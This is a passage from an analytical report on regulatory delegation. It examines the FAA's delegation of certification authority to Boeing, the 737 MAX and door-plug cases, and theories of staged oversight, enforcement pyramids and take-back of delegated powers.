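Where back-checks are possible, they also matter for any stage gate that relies on reports from checkers paid by the firms they check. If a regulator in Gujarat had used the ordinary audits to decide which plants should get fewer inspections, it would have passed 93 percent of them on particulates, including most of those breaking the limit. To discover this, it needed its own random sample, collected by someone the plants did not pay.

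## Aircraft certification: how authority passed to Boeing, was withdrawn and was returned

Boeing pays the employees who check its aircraft for the FAA, so their conflict of interest is more direct than that of an auditor whose client can replace it. Aviation is also the clearest case of a government delegating safety work, taking part of it back after a disaster and later returning that part in announced steps.

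The FAA certifies airliners at two levels. It approves a new model's design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate at the end of production. Boeing employees have worked on both for the agency. The errors behind the 737 MAX crashes concerned the design, but the power the FAA withdrew from Boeing in 2019 and fully restored in 2026 was that of issuing airworthiness certificates.

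### From individual designees to a company unit

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Before 2005 it relied heavily on designated engineering representatives, private engineers it chose itself to examine and test designs on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but all dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw them. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

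In October 2005 the FAA published the rule that created the ODA programme, which took full effect four years later. Under ODA, a company with enough experience as a delegate can appoint the members of its own certification unit with minimal FAA involvement. Boeing switched to ODA in 2009, and by 2019 its unit had about 1,500 members.

| | Individual designees | Members of Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|
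| Who appoints them | The FAA | Boeing |
| Who oversees their work | A contact at the FAA | Boeing managers |
| How they reach the FAA | Directly | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |
| Who pays them | Their employer or clients | Boeing |

Boeing's designees had been sending the FAA's experts many questions. To save the experts time, the FAA wanted Boeing's managers to filter these questions. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review of the 737 MAX's certification. The reviewers found that members of the unit could contact the FAA only about technical matters, to understand a documented method of showing compliance. They concluded that this kept members from raising concerns freely.

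The careers of the unit's members also depended on the company. PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, three unions that represent the FAA's certification staff, had warned in their *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) that the unit's management influenced members' raises and promotions, and that members feared retaliation if they contradicted the company. In several cases, the unit's members had refused to answer questions about compliance in meetings with both the FAA and the unit's managers.

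A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees once expected to lose their livelihoods if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would, but that this check had disappeared. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the FAA seldom dismissed designees. In one case, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns about a designee and its refusal to renew the appointment.

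The FAA created a separate office to supervise Boeing's unit. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported that the office would start with eight people, two of them engineers, and grow to about 30 as Boeing's employees took on more responsibility. By 2019 it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. There was about one engineer for every 60 members of Boeing's unit, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The unions complained that the office concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

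### How the delegated share grew

The FAA intended to delegate designs that were well understood or low in risk, and to stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. On the 737 MAX, according to the House committee, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87 percent. The items that the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents for the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

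Other published figures are higher because they count different things. According to FAA data for 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The unions cite an FAA scorecard that put the delegated share of compliance findings at over 99 percent, and say that Boeing made over 95 percent of the findings on the 787. None of these percentages accounts for how dangerous a mistake would be, so an agency that delegates 99 percent of findings could keep more of the critical ones than an agency that delegates half.

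Industry helped make the case for this growth. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to review its certification process together with the industry. The committee's co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA office responsible for large airliners, and a Boeing manager who worked on the company's ODA unit. The unions say that Bahrami was the only FAA representative and that the committee included none of the agency's technical specialists. The committee recommended delegating more work, including work on noise, emissions and maintenance instructions.

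The committee argued that the FAA could not keep up with a growing number of certification projects, though its own chart showed that the number had been stable for nine years. The committee attributed this to companies holding back applications because of the FAA's system for scheduling projects. The unions added data for 2013 to 2015 and still found no increase. They also questioned the consulting firm McKinsey, which had predicted growth in a 2015 report to FAA management. The unions say that McKinsey admitted its figures came from the industry's marketing projections.

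Bahrami left the FAA in 2013 to become a vice president of the manufacturers' trade association, where he continued to support wider delegation. He later returned to the FAA as its top safety official.

Boeing helped lead the committee that recommended more delegation, and some of the supporting forecasts came from the industry. This is the best evidence in the case that the industry captured the delegation process. But Congress had asked for industry participation, and the unions had their own interest, since the changes would reduce their members' role in certification. The unions' workload figures are easier to check than their account of who influenced whom.

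The 787 had already shown how delegating a compliance finding can undermine a rule. Its lithium batteries were prone to fire, and no existing regulation covered their use on the aircraft. According to the unions, an FAA specialist told Boeing at their first meeting that the batteries needed a fireproof enclosure vented to the outside. Boeing objected to the weight, cost and delay. FAA engineers then wrote special requirements barring smoke and fluid from the pressurized part of the aircraft, believing that Boeing would have to build an enclosure to meet them. But the FAA let Boeing decide whether the design complied. Boeing's designee wrongly assumed that the batteries could not vent and concluded that no enclosure was necessary.

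In January 2013 batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The agency had not grounded an American-built airliner since 1979. The aircraft returned to service three and a half months later, after Boeing agreed to enclose the batteries.

Neither this nor Boeing's compliance record stopped the expansion of delegation. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, mostly because it had failed to correct known problems or stop them recurring, or had informed the agency late. The FAA settled all 13 that December. Boeing paid $12 million, faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, and promised to introduce a safety management system. The two most senior people in its ODA unit also had to stop advocating for the company. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations, but that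 the FAA had not imposed further penalties.

Boeing's share of the certification work on the 737 MAX was rising during the same period. If the FAA had been using stage gates, 13 open investigations into the company should have been a reason to stop increasing that share. The investigations raised doubts about whether Boeing would report problems to the FAA, which any delegate has to do. They did not prove that Boeing was unfit to judge the MAX's design, because they covered several aircraft programmes and often concerned manufacturing.

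In early 2017 the FAA was planning to reduce its direct involvement further. According to the unions, the share of certification resources devoted to checking compliance during a project would fall from about 40 percent to 15 percent, and more work would shift to audits after approval. The unions warned that these audits would only sample the findings, many months or years later, and would probably miss unsafe designs. The FAA's representative in the talks replied that this description was incomplete, and that management also wanted to concentrate resources on the greatest risks. The reorganization cannot explain the approval of the 737 MAX, because it took effect in July 2017, four months after the FAA approved the aircraft.

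### The software and the two crashes

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor on the outside of the aircraft measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

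The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing expected pilots to recognize the problem and cut electrical power to the stabilizer. But it had removed MCAS from the flight crew's manual, with the FAA's permission, and few pilots knew the software existed.

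On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft without knowing how the previous crew had saved it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The two crashes killed 346 people.

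### What Boeing's designees knew and the FAA did not

In a simulator test in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The House committee found references to the test in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. Several of Boeing's designees knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and Boeing could find no record that anyone had.

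At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing designee agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the group had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

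Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 and gave it more power to move the stabilizer. The company did not update the relevant certification plans or notify the FAA office that supervised Boeing. FAA test pilots in Seattle learned of the change because it affected their flight tests, but they did not tell other parts of the agency. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements agreed to remove MCAS from the manual without knowing that the software had become more powerful. Delegation explains only part of the failure, because some people at the FAA already knew of the change.

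In June 2016 a designee asked whether repeated MCAS activations could overwhelm a pilot's attempts to correct them. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and found "no real requirement violation". The concern never reached the FAA. A finding of compliance does not establish that a design is safe. In this case, no specific requirement prohibited the hazard the designee had noticed, which later contributed to both crashes.

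Boeing surveyed its designees in November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX. The committee's report describes the main result inconsistently. One passage says 39 percent of the designees had experienced "undue pressure", while another says 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. Even the second version should have worried a supervisor, especially as 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two senior managers of the MAX programme said they had known about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

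### Would the FAA have caught the fault itself?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if FAA specialists had known all the details of MCAS, they would probably have noticed that it could overpower other flight controls. FAA managers' behavior makes it less certain that the agency would have acted on a warning from them. In December 2019 the committee's staff asked Bahrami whether the discoveries about MCAS after the Lion Air crash had seriously concerned him. He said no, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene.

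The FAA had made a similar assumption in a formal risk analysis five weeks after the Lion Air crash, supposing that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to MCAS. The agency didn't have Boeing's simulator result, which might have led it to assume a higher failure rate. It allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In early 2019 an internal FAA review of MCAS found no regulatory violations by Boeing. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

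The type of approval also limited what the FAA examined. Because the MAX was a derivative of an earlier 737, certification focused on the parts that had changed and the areas they affected. The technical review warned that this approach could miss how a seemingly small change affects the whole aircraft and its crew. Government engineers working under the same rules might have missed such effects too.

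The committee describes the crashes as partly the "pernicious result of regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent by the industry, and the evidence of intent is strongest for what Boeing withheld. Its employees chose how to describe MCAS in order to reduce scrutiny, and MCAS then received less. The evidence that Boeing steered the FAA's decisions is weaker. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, but this alone doesn't establish why.

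In a survey that the FAA commissioned in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in its certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's wider safety organization answered the survey, so unhappy employees may have been overrepresented.

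### What the government took back

The FAA left Boeing's ODA in place after the crashes and withdrew only the power to issue airworthiness certificates, first for the 737 MAX and later for the 787. This gave the FAA an additional check on each finished aircraft. The check could not correct a bad design, because an airworthiness certificate only confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

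In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress addressed the design problem partly by limiting the FAA's power to delegate tasks that involve safety-critical design features. Before delegating them, the agency must review and verify all the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior, including how pilots will respond. This requirement is aimed at the gap between the four seconds that the FAA's guidance assumed for a pilot's response and the ten that Boeing's pilot needed. These tasks are thus partly reserved for the FAA, which must do the most important checking itself.

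The act also addressed the treatment of designees by ordering an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA had separately accused Boeing of pressuring designees at its 787 plant in South Carolina and proposed fines of $1.25 million, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*. Most of the proposed fines concerned the structure of the ODA programme there. Between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two units had reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions, so even the limited separation that the FAA required between the ODA and the rest of the company had not been maintained.

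When Boeing's ODA came up for renewal in May 2022, the FAA extended it for three years instead of the usual five. Senator Maria Cantwell quotes the FAA's letter to Boeing in correspondence published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The FAA wanted to assess improvements in six areas:

- interference with the unit's members
- the unit's independence
- the speed of corrective action
- Boeing's procedures manual
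- its self-audits
- its safety management system, which Boeing had already promised in the 2015 settlement

Before the next renewal, the FAA expected proof that the improvements worked. This was closer to a stage gate than anything the agency had used during the original expansion, because Boeing knew in advance what would be examined. But the passage that Cantwell quotes contains no measurable targets, so the FAA could later judge almost any amount of progress sufficient or insufficient.

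### The door-plug accident

In August 2023, FAA officials who supervised Boeing asked their superiors to return the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, citing steady improvement in the quality of its aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the request in an October 2024 report, which Cantwell's letter summarizes. FAA data had shown an increase in the average number of problems per inspection each month.

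Cantwell interprets this as evidence that quality was declining. The inspector general, in the words she quotes, more cautiously calls it "an expected increase". Inspectors may find more problems per inspection because production is worse or because they are more thorough. Either way, the figures didn't clearly support the officials' claim that quality was improving.

In August 2023, FAA officials asked senior officials to let Boeing issue certificates again. That same month, a 737 MAX fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory with damaged rivets. In January 2024, before the request had been approved, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of that aircraft during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA then stopped the return of authority. If the accident had happened a few months later, Boeing might already have been issuing certificates again.

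The accident also showed a limit of the earlier decision to withdraw Boeing's authority. The FAA had kept the power to issue 737 MAX certificates since 2019, so it, rather than Boeing, had certified this aircraft at the end of production, and the aircraft still entered service with a defect.

The FAA then capped production of the 737 MAX. Withdrawing certificates from Boeing had created more work for the agency's inspectors, but a cap put most of the burden on the company. The cap also gave Boeing a financial reason to improve, because it earns money by delivering aircraft.

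The expert panel ordered by Congress published its report in February 2024. The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and manufacturers with delegated powers of their own. It found that Boeing's ODA arrangement "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", which could affect how well ODA members did their delegated work. The inspector general later cited 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all of them in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking each one.

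### What evidence supported the return

The inspector general had recommended that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet before the agency returned any authority to it. The FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025. In April 2025, Cantwell pointed out that this deadline fell months after the decision on renewing Boeing's ODA. She asked the acting head of the FAA whether Boeing had met the 2022 conditions and what criteria the agency had set for returning authority over the certificates.

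The FAA renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. On 26 September it announced that Boeing could issue some airworthiness certificates again from 29 September, one day before the deadline for the criteria. The FAA cited "a thorough review of Boeing's ongoing production quality" but named no criteria and published no results. It may have set criteria internally, but outsiders could not tell whether it chose them before or after it saw Boeing's figures.

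Alternating weeks was still an improvement on the 2023 plan, because the FAA could see how Boeing used some of its authority before returning the rest. Production methods, suppliers and aircraft types were also likely to be similar from one week to the next. The FAA based the full return on comparable findings over eight months, but the conclusions they support could depend on how the agency collected them.

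If Boeing's employees and FAA inspectors each recorded the problems they found in their own weeks, similar totals would suggest that they were about equally strict. If the FAA recorded the problems in both weeks, similar totals would show that the aircraft were of similar quality, but not that Boeing's employees would have rejected the bad ones. The announcement doesn't specify who recorded the problems, how many aircraft the FAA compared or how serious the problems were.

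Boeing also knew in advance which weeks were its own, and its signatories knew that the FAA was comparing them with government inspectors, so they had a reason to be especially careful during the trial. A good result under observation is therefore weaker evidence of how the same people will behave in three years, when a late delivery might cost the company money. The unannounced back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem.

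A short trial also cannot reveal much about rare faults. Suppose, for illustration, that one aircraft in 500 leaves the factory with a serious hidden defect, and that Boeing and the FAA each sign for 150 aircraft. There is about a 55 percent chance (0.998^300) that none of the 300 has such a defect, in which case the trial would not test whether either side could catch one. It could still reveal differences in common problems, which may indicate how carefully people work.

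The full return of Boeing's authority to issue certificates took effect on 20 July 2026. When the FAA announced it, the agency promised to monitor Boeing's safety culture but didn't say what result would make it withdraw that authority again. Boeing knows from the withdrawals of 2019 and 2022 that the FAA will take back this power, but it doesn't know how bad its results would have to be for that to happen.

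### The case for delegation

In August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, despite more than ten million flights a year. The FAA relied increasingly on delegated certification work throughout this period, so the record is evidence against the claim that delegation is inherently reckless.

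The safety record is less helpful for judging how much to delegate. It covers American airlines rather than all FAA-certified aircraft, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. Passenger deaths also depend on pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. In 2017 the unions called it the safest time in aviation history and used the same record to argue for the opposite policy, which was to keep FAA engineers directly involved in certification.

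The unions also gave examples of hazards that those engineers had caught. On the 787, Boeing moved the inlets of the fuel pumps to save weight and simplify the design. FAA engineers realized that when the aircraft lifted its nose for takeoff, water at the bottom of the tank could flow to the pumps and stop both engines. Boeing changed the design. The unions chose examples that supported their case, but this one shows that government review can matter even when the company does over 95 percent of the work.

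The other main defense of delegation is that the FAA has too few people to do the work itself. It would have to be far larger to replace Boeing's 1,500 designees. Aviation authorities in other countries also rely on manufacturers' employees because those employees know the product.

That is a strong argument against ending delegation, but it doesn't explain why the FAA's oversight of Boeing was so thin. The unions reported that the certification service's total staff had grown while its workload stayed flat, but that managers had assigned the extra people elsewhere. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many people it needed to oversee its delegates. Inspectors often recorded minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of problems that could endanger an aircraft. The shortage was therefore partly the result of management decisions,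 and hiring alone would not have fixed it.

For airworthiness certificates, the FAA's argument that its inspectors are more useful elsewhere is fairly convincing. The door-plug accident happened to an aircraft that the agency itself had certified, which suggests that faults are easier to find during assembly than at final certification. The FAA could reasonably let Boeing issue the certificates again, even if it still had some doubts about the company, provided that the inspectors move to the factory floor.

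Design work is different because one mistaken finding can affect every aircraft of a model and may stay hidden until an unusual failure in flight. Eight months of good production findings are little evidence of whether Boeing's designees would now report a ten-second simulator result to the FAA. The best test would be how often they bring the agency unwelcome information about a new design, and whether Boeing's managers punish them for it.

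## Does moving in stages prevent capture?

The FAA returned Boeing's certification authority in steps and could have stopped after any of them. In theory, this should protect against capture. A company that expects to lose authority for bad work has a reason to do good work, and a supervisor that hands over one task at a time can limit the damage if it misjudges the company. But the protection depends on whether the supervisor will revoke authority and how soon it will restore it, and the industry can influence both decisions.

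### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) make the best-known argument for adjusting oversight to a firm's behavior. They propose that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only if the firm won't cooperate. The next steps might be a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent revocation. They draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base. A second pyramid, for a whole industry, starts with self-regulation and rises to government rules with mandatory punishment if self-regulation fails.

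The regulator should also forgive a firm that returns to compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow this idea from John Scholz, whose work includes *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. Scholz treats regulation as a repeated game in which the firm can comply or evade and the regulator can cooperate or punish. In any single round, the firm gains by evading and the regulator gains by punishing, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scholz recommends tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes it promptly, and cooperates again once it complies.

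The pyramid needs intermediate steps because a regulator whose only sanction is closing a firm can rarely use it. The SEC had this problem with the New York Stock Exchange before 1975. Staged delegation can provide these steps. A supervisor that can withdraw one task for one product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, is more likely to act than one that must take back every delegated task.

Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies suggests another reason to begin gently. Inspectors who behaved like friendly advisers learned more than those who behaved like police. Safety managers would privately show them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on the repairs. Ayres and Braithwaite add that people have more reason to volunteer such information if they know the agency sometimes punishes. An agency that supervises industry delegates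 depends on this kind of information, which the FAA did not get from Boeing's designees about MCAS.

Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's earlier study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that their powers made persuasion work, but admit that the data couldn't show how effective the agencies were. An agency may rarely use its powers because firms comply out of fear of them, or because the firms have captured it.

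The pyramid also differs from staged delegation in that Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to begin with self-regulation and let an industry lose it through bad conduct, rather than begin with government control and make the industry earn its authority. Their argument therefore supports take-backs more directly than it supports stage gates.

### Company rules with public penalties

The second pyramid includes an option between self-regulation and direct government control, which Braithwaite had proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each company writes rules for its own operations, and an agency approves them or sends them back. An internal compliance group then inspects the company, while government inspectors mainly check that the group is independent and tough enough. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law.

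American coal mining already worked partly this way. Mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and the federal mine safety agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a mine official received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow the company's plan. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking privately written rules.

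The proposal's main protection against capture is a legal duty on the compliance group's director to tell the regulator if management overrules the group. A director who stays silent commits a crime. Boeing's designees had no such duty regarding the MCAS simulator test.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a company can still put pressure on its compliance group by reshuffling the group's staff or refusing their travel requests. They also want the group's routine reports to stay confidential, and would require disclosure only when management refuses to fix a violation or discipline those responsible. This should encourage frank reports, but a supervisor deciding whether to move the company to the next stage would not know how many violations it had found and fixed. Outsiders lack similar information about the companies INPO grades, because those grades are confidential.

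### An outside group at the table

The cooperation that makes persuasion work also helps an industry capture its regulator. The Australian agencies were less likely to prosecute when they supervised few firms, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. Repeated contact builds trust, but it also lets a firm learn which officials it can influence. The risk is especially high for a supervisor that spends years with one large delegate. An agency can reduce the risk by rotating its inspectors or limiting their discretion, though both make cooperation harder.

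Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a public-interest group as a third party, which they call tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. It could be a trade union in workplace safety, or even a business association, such as one for car rental firms in a dispute over the quality of cars. Rival groups could compete for the role, which should discourage the group that holds it from getting too close to the industry.

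Such a group could examine the evidence at the end of a stage, before the supervisor hands over more authority. In Boeing's case, it could have asked how much difference the FAA would accept between Boeing's findings and the agency's own.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. This is a serious problem in technical fields, where a group may depend on the industry for expertise or money. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that legal rights alone aren't enough, and want the state to help weaker groups hire competent consultants. But those groups might then hesitate to criticize the government that pays for their consultants.

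### When a firm's record decides how closely it is inspected

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered a mathematical explanation for why firms might obey rules that regulators seldom enforce. In Connecticut, regulators recorded about 800 pollution violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, which averaged $221, according to Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. Firms nevertheless seemed to comply most of the time. (Part of the puzzle may be bad data. Heyes also cites a 1979 government estimate that only 3 percent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.)

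In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the lenient group and punishes its violations lightly or not at all, while it inspects the strict group more often and imposes larger fines. If an inspector catches a firm in the lenient group breaking the rules, the regulator moves it to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that is found complying gets a chance to return to the lenient group. Because of that chance, it may comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine.

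*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) models how firms respond to being in a strict or lenient enforcement group. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, those with very high costs never do, and those in between comply in the strict group and cheat in the lenient one. A firm that always complies has no reason to avoid the strict group, because the only costs of close inspection in the model are compliance and fines.

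Stage gates are unreliable for middling firms, which comply until they earn more lenient treatment and then stop. Such a firm's good record under close inspection is genuine, but it doesn't predict how the firm will behave afterwards.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model on 114 students, who repeatedly chose whether to comply. The lenient group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. The strict group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. In one version, compliance cost 200, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150, but students in that group who were inspected and found complying had a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group.

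Students complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient group. In a similar earlier experiment, the rates were 75 and 12 percent. Across versions of the experiment, violations increased when the chance of return was lower, as the model predicts, but behavior changed less sharply than predicted. The experiment made cheating in the lenient group profitable and gave students no reputation to protect, so it doesn't show how often real companies would cheat.

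The model also assumes that the regulator knows a lot about the firms. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the model's results may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. Supervisors often delegate because the industry knows more than they do, so they are likely to lack this information.

Another explanation for Harrington's puzzle, offered in *Regulatory dealing*, is that an agency tolerates violations in some areas to get better compliance in others. A supervisor that had delegated several tasks to one company could make the same trade, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that trade from capture.

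Friesen proposes a cheaper version of Harrington's scheme, in which the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and releases them only after an inspection shows that they comply. The scheme works only for a limited range of compliance costs and targets. Random selection also helps when oversight is delegated, because no official decides which firms to inspect more closely, so firms have no such decision to lobby against.

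### A worked example of take-back

A simple model illustrates how capture can weaken the threat to take back oversight. It adapts Harrington's idea that a violation affects how the supervisor treats a firm later, and adds a yearly burden from closer oversight, such as delays while the firm waits for government inspectors. This burden makes even a normally compliant firm worse off under closer oversight.

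Suppose a trusted firm can save c a year by breaking the rules. The supervisor detects a violation with probability p and then imposes a fine, F. With probability q, it also takes back the firm's authority starting the next year. The firm must then comply and bear a yearly cost, k, until the supervisor restores its authority, which happens with probability r each year. The discount factor, β, is the value today of one dollar next year.

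The first year of closer oversight costs the firm βk in today's money. A second year follows only if the supervisor has not restored the firm's authority, and it lies a year further off, so its expected cost is β(1 − r) times the first year's. Each later year shrinks by the same factor. Added together, these costs come to βk/(1 − β(1 − r)). Multiplying by q allows for the chance that detection doesn't lead to take-back. Adding the fine and multiplying by p gives the expected cost of a violation. The firm complies if compliance costs no more than that:

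c ≤ p[F + qβk/(1 − β(1 − r))]

With c = 10, F = 5, k = 20 and β = 0.9, the results are:

| Situation | p | q | r | Expected cost of violating | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-back always follows detection and lasts five years on average | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Take-back always follows but lasts one year | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | No |
| Take-back follows half the time and lasts five years on average | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.4 | No |
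| Take-back always follows and lasts five years on average, but the supervisor detects half as many violations | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | No |

With p at 0.2, the fine adds only 1 to the expected cost of a violation, so nearly all the deterrence comes from take-back. Starting from the values in the first row, the firm stops complying if q falls below 0.7 or if the average take-back lasts less than three years.

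Capture can therefore work through q and r without changing the safety rules, the fine or the number of inspections. The industry only has to persuade the supervisor that a violation doesn't justify take-back, or that the company has reformed and deserves its authority back. Either decision can look reasonable on its own. In 2023, for example, FAA officials argued on doubtful evidence that Boeing had reformed and deserved its authority back.

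The firm also has plenty of reason to lobby. In the first row, take-back costs it 64 in today's money. Once the supervisor has detected a violation, halving the chance of take-back would gain the firm 32, more than three years' compliance costs. A harsher take-back deters more violations, but it also gives the firm more reason to lobby against it. Heyes describes a similar problem in models of ordinary fines, where a larger fine can lead to more violations if firms can spend money on fighting it.

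A preset rule could make q harder to influence. The Basel Committee tried this with its red zone for trading models, though it left supervisors some room for waivers. A minimum term could do the same for r. Making take-back permanent would deter firms even more, but Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in a penalty group it can never leave.

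How quickly a supervisor should return authority also depends on which firm it wants to influence. The prospect of a slow return deters a firm that still has its authority, but a firm that has lost it has more reason to improve if the return is quick. A fixed minimum term followed by a return in steps could partly achieve both effects, provided the supervisor announces the conditions in advance.

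The model assumes that a firm breaks rules deliberately and knows the odds. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or incompetence, which the threat of take-back may do little to prevent. It also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but a manager who expects to leave soon may care little about a take-back that would fall on a successor.

### How delegation can weaken the supervisor

The last row of the table shows what can happen if a supervisor loses skill. Officials learn to recognize bad work partly by doing the work, and once the delegate takes it over, the agency has less reason to replace officials who retire. The understaffed local authorities in English building control may be an example.

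It is hard to tell how much of this loss delegation causes. England's shortage of inspectors is national, and management decisions were partly to blame at the FAA. None of these cases includes a measure of an agency's skill before and after it delegated. A supervisor can also protect its skill by keeping a random share of the work, or it can draw on outside experts, as the Gujarat researchers did.

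Supervisors usually reward a good record with fewer inspections, and even a skilled supervisor detects less when it inspects less. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, the yearly cost of closer oversight has to rise from 20 to about 30 to keep the firm compliant. A supervisor should therefore strengthen the threat of take-back when it moves a company to a later stage. In practice, the threat often weakens because the supervisor has come to depend on the company.

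This dependence lowers q. Many English local authorities would struggle to absorb the work of even one failed inspection company, so a threat to take over all private inspections would be hard to believe. The FAA could resume issuing Boeing's certificates, but it could not have replaced the company's designees.

Moving in stages protects best against capture at the beginning, when the supervisor has handed over little and can still do the work itself. The protection is weakest in the later stages because the company has most of the authority by then and the supervisor may have lost the means to take it back.

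### How the sectors compare

The table covers eight cases in which a private body gained or already held oversight tasks. It omits INPO and Responsible Care because the government transferred no tasks to them. The fifth column shows the time from the start of the arrangement to the main take-back.

| Case | Who set the gate | What evidence opened it | What triggered take-back | How long it took | Did authority return? |
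|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers (NASD) | Congress, in a 1938 act that the SEC and an industry group sponsored | No test of performance | Scandal over price quotes | 58 years | The NASD kept its tasks, but industry committees lost control of prosecutions |
| Electricity (NERC) | Congress, using NERC's draft | Failure of voluntary standards in the 2003 blackout | No major take-back | – | – |
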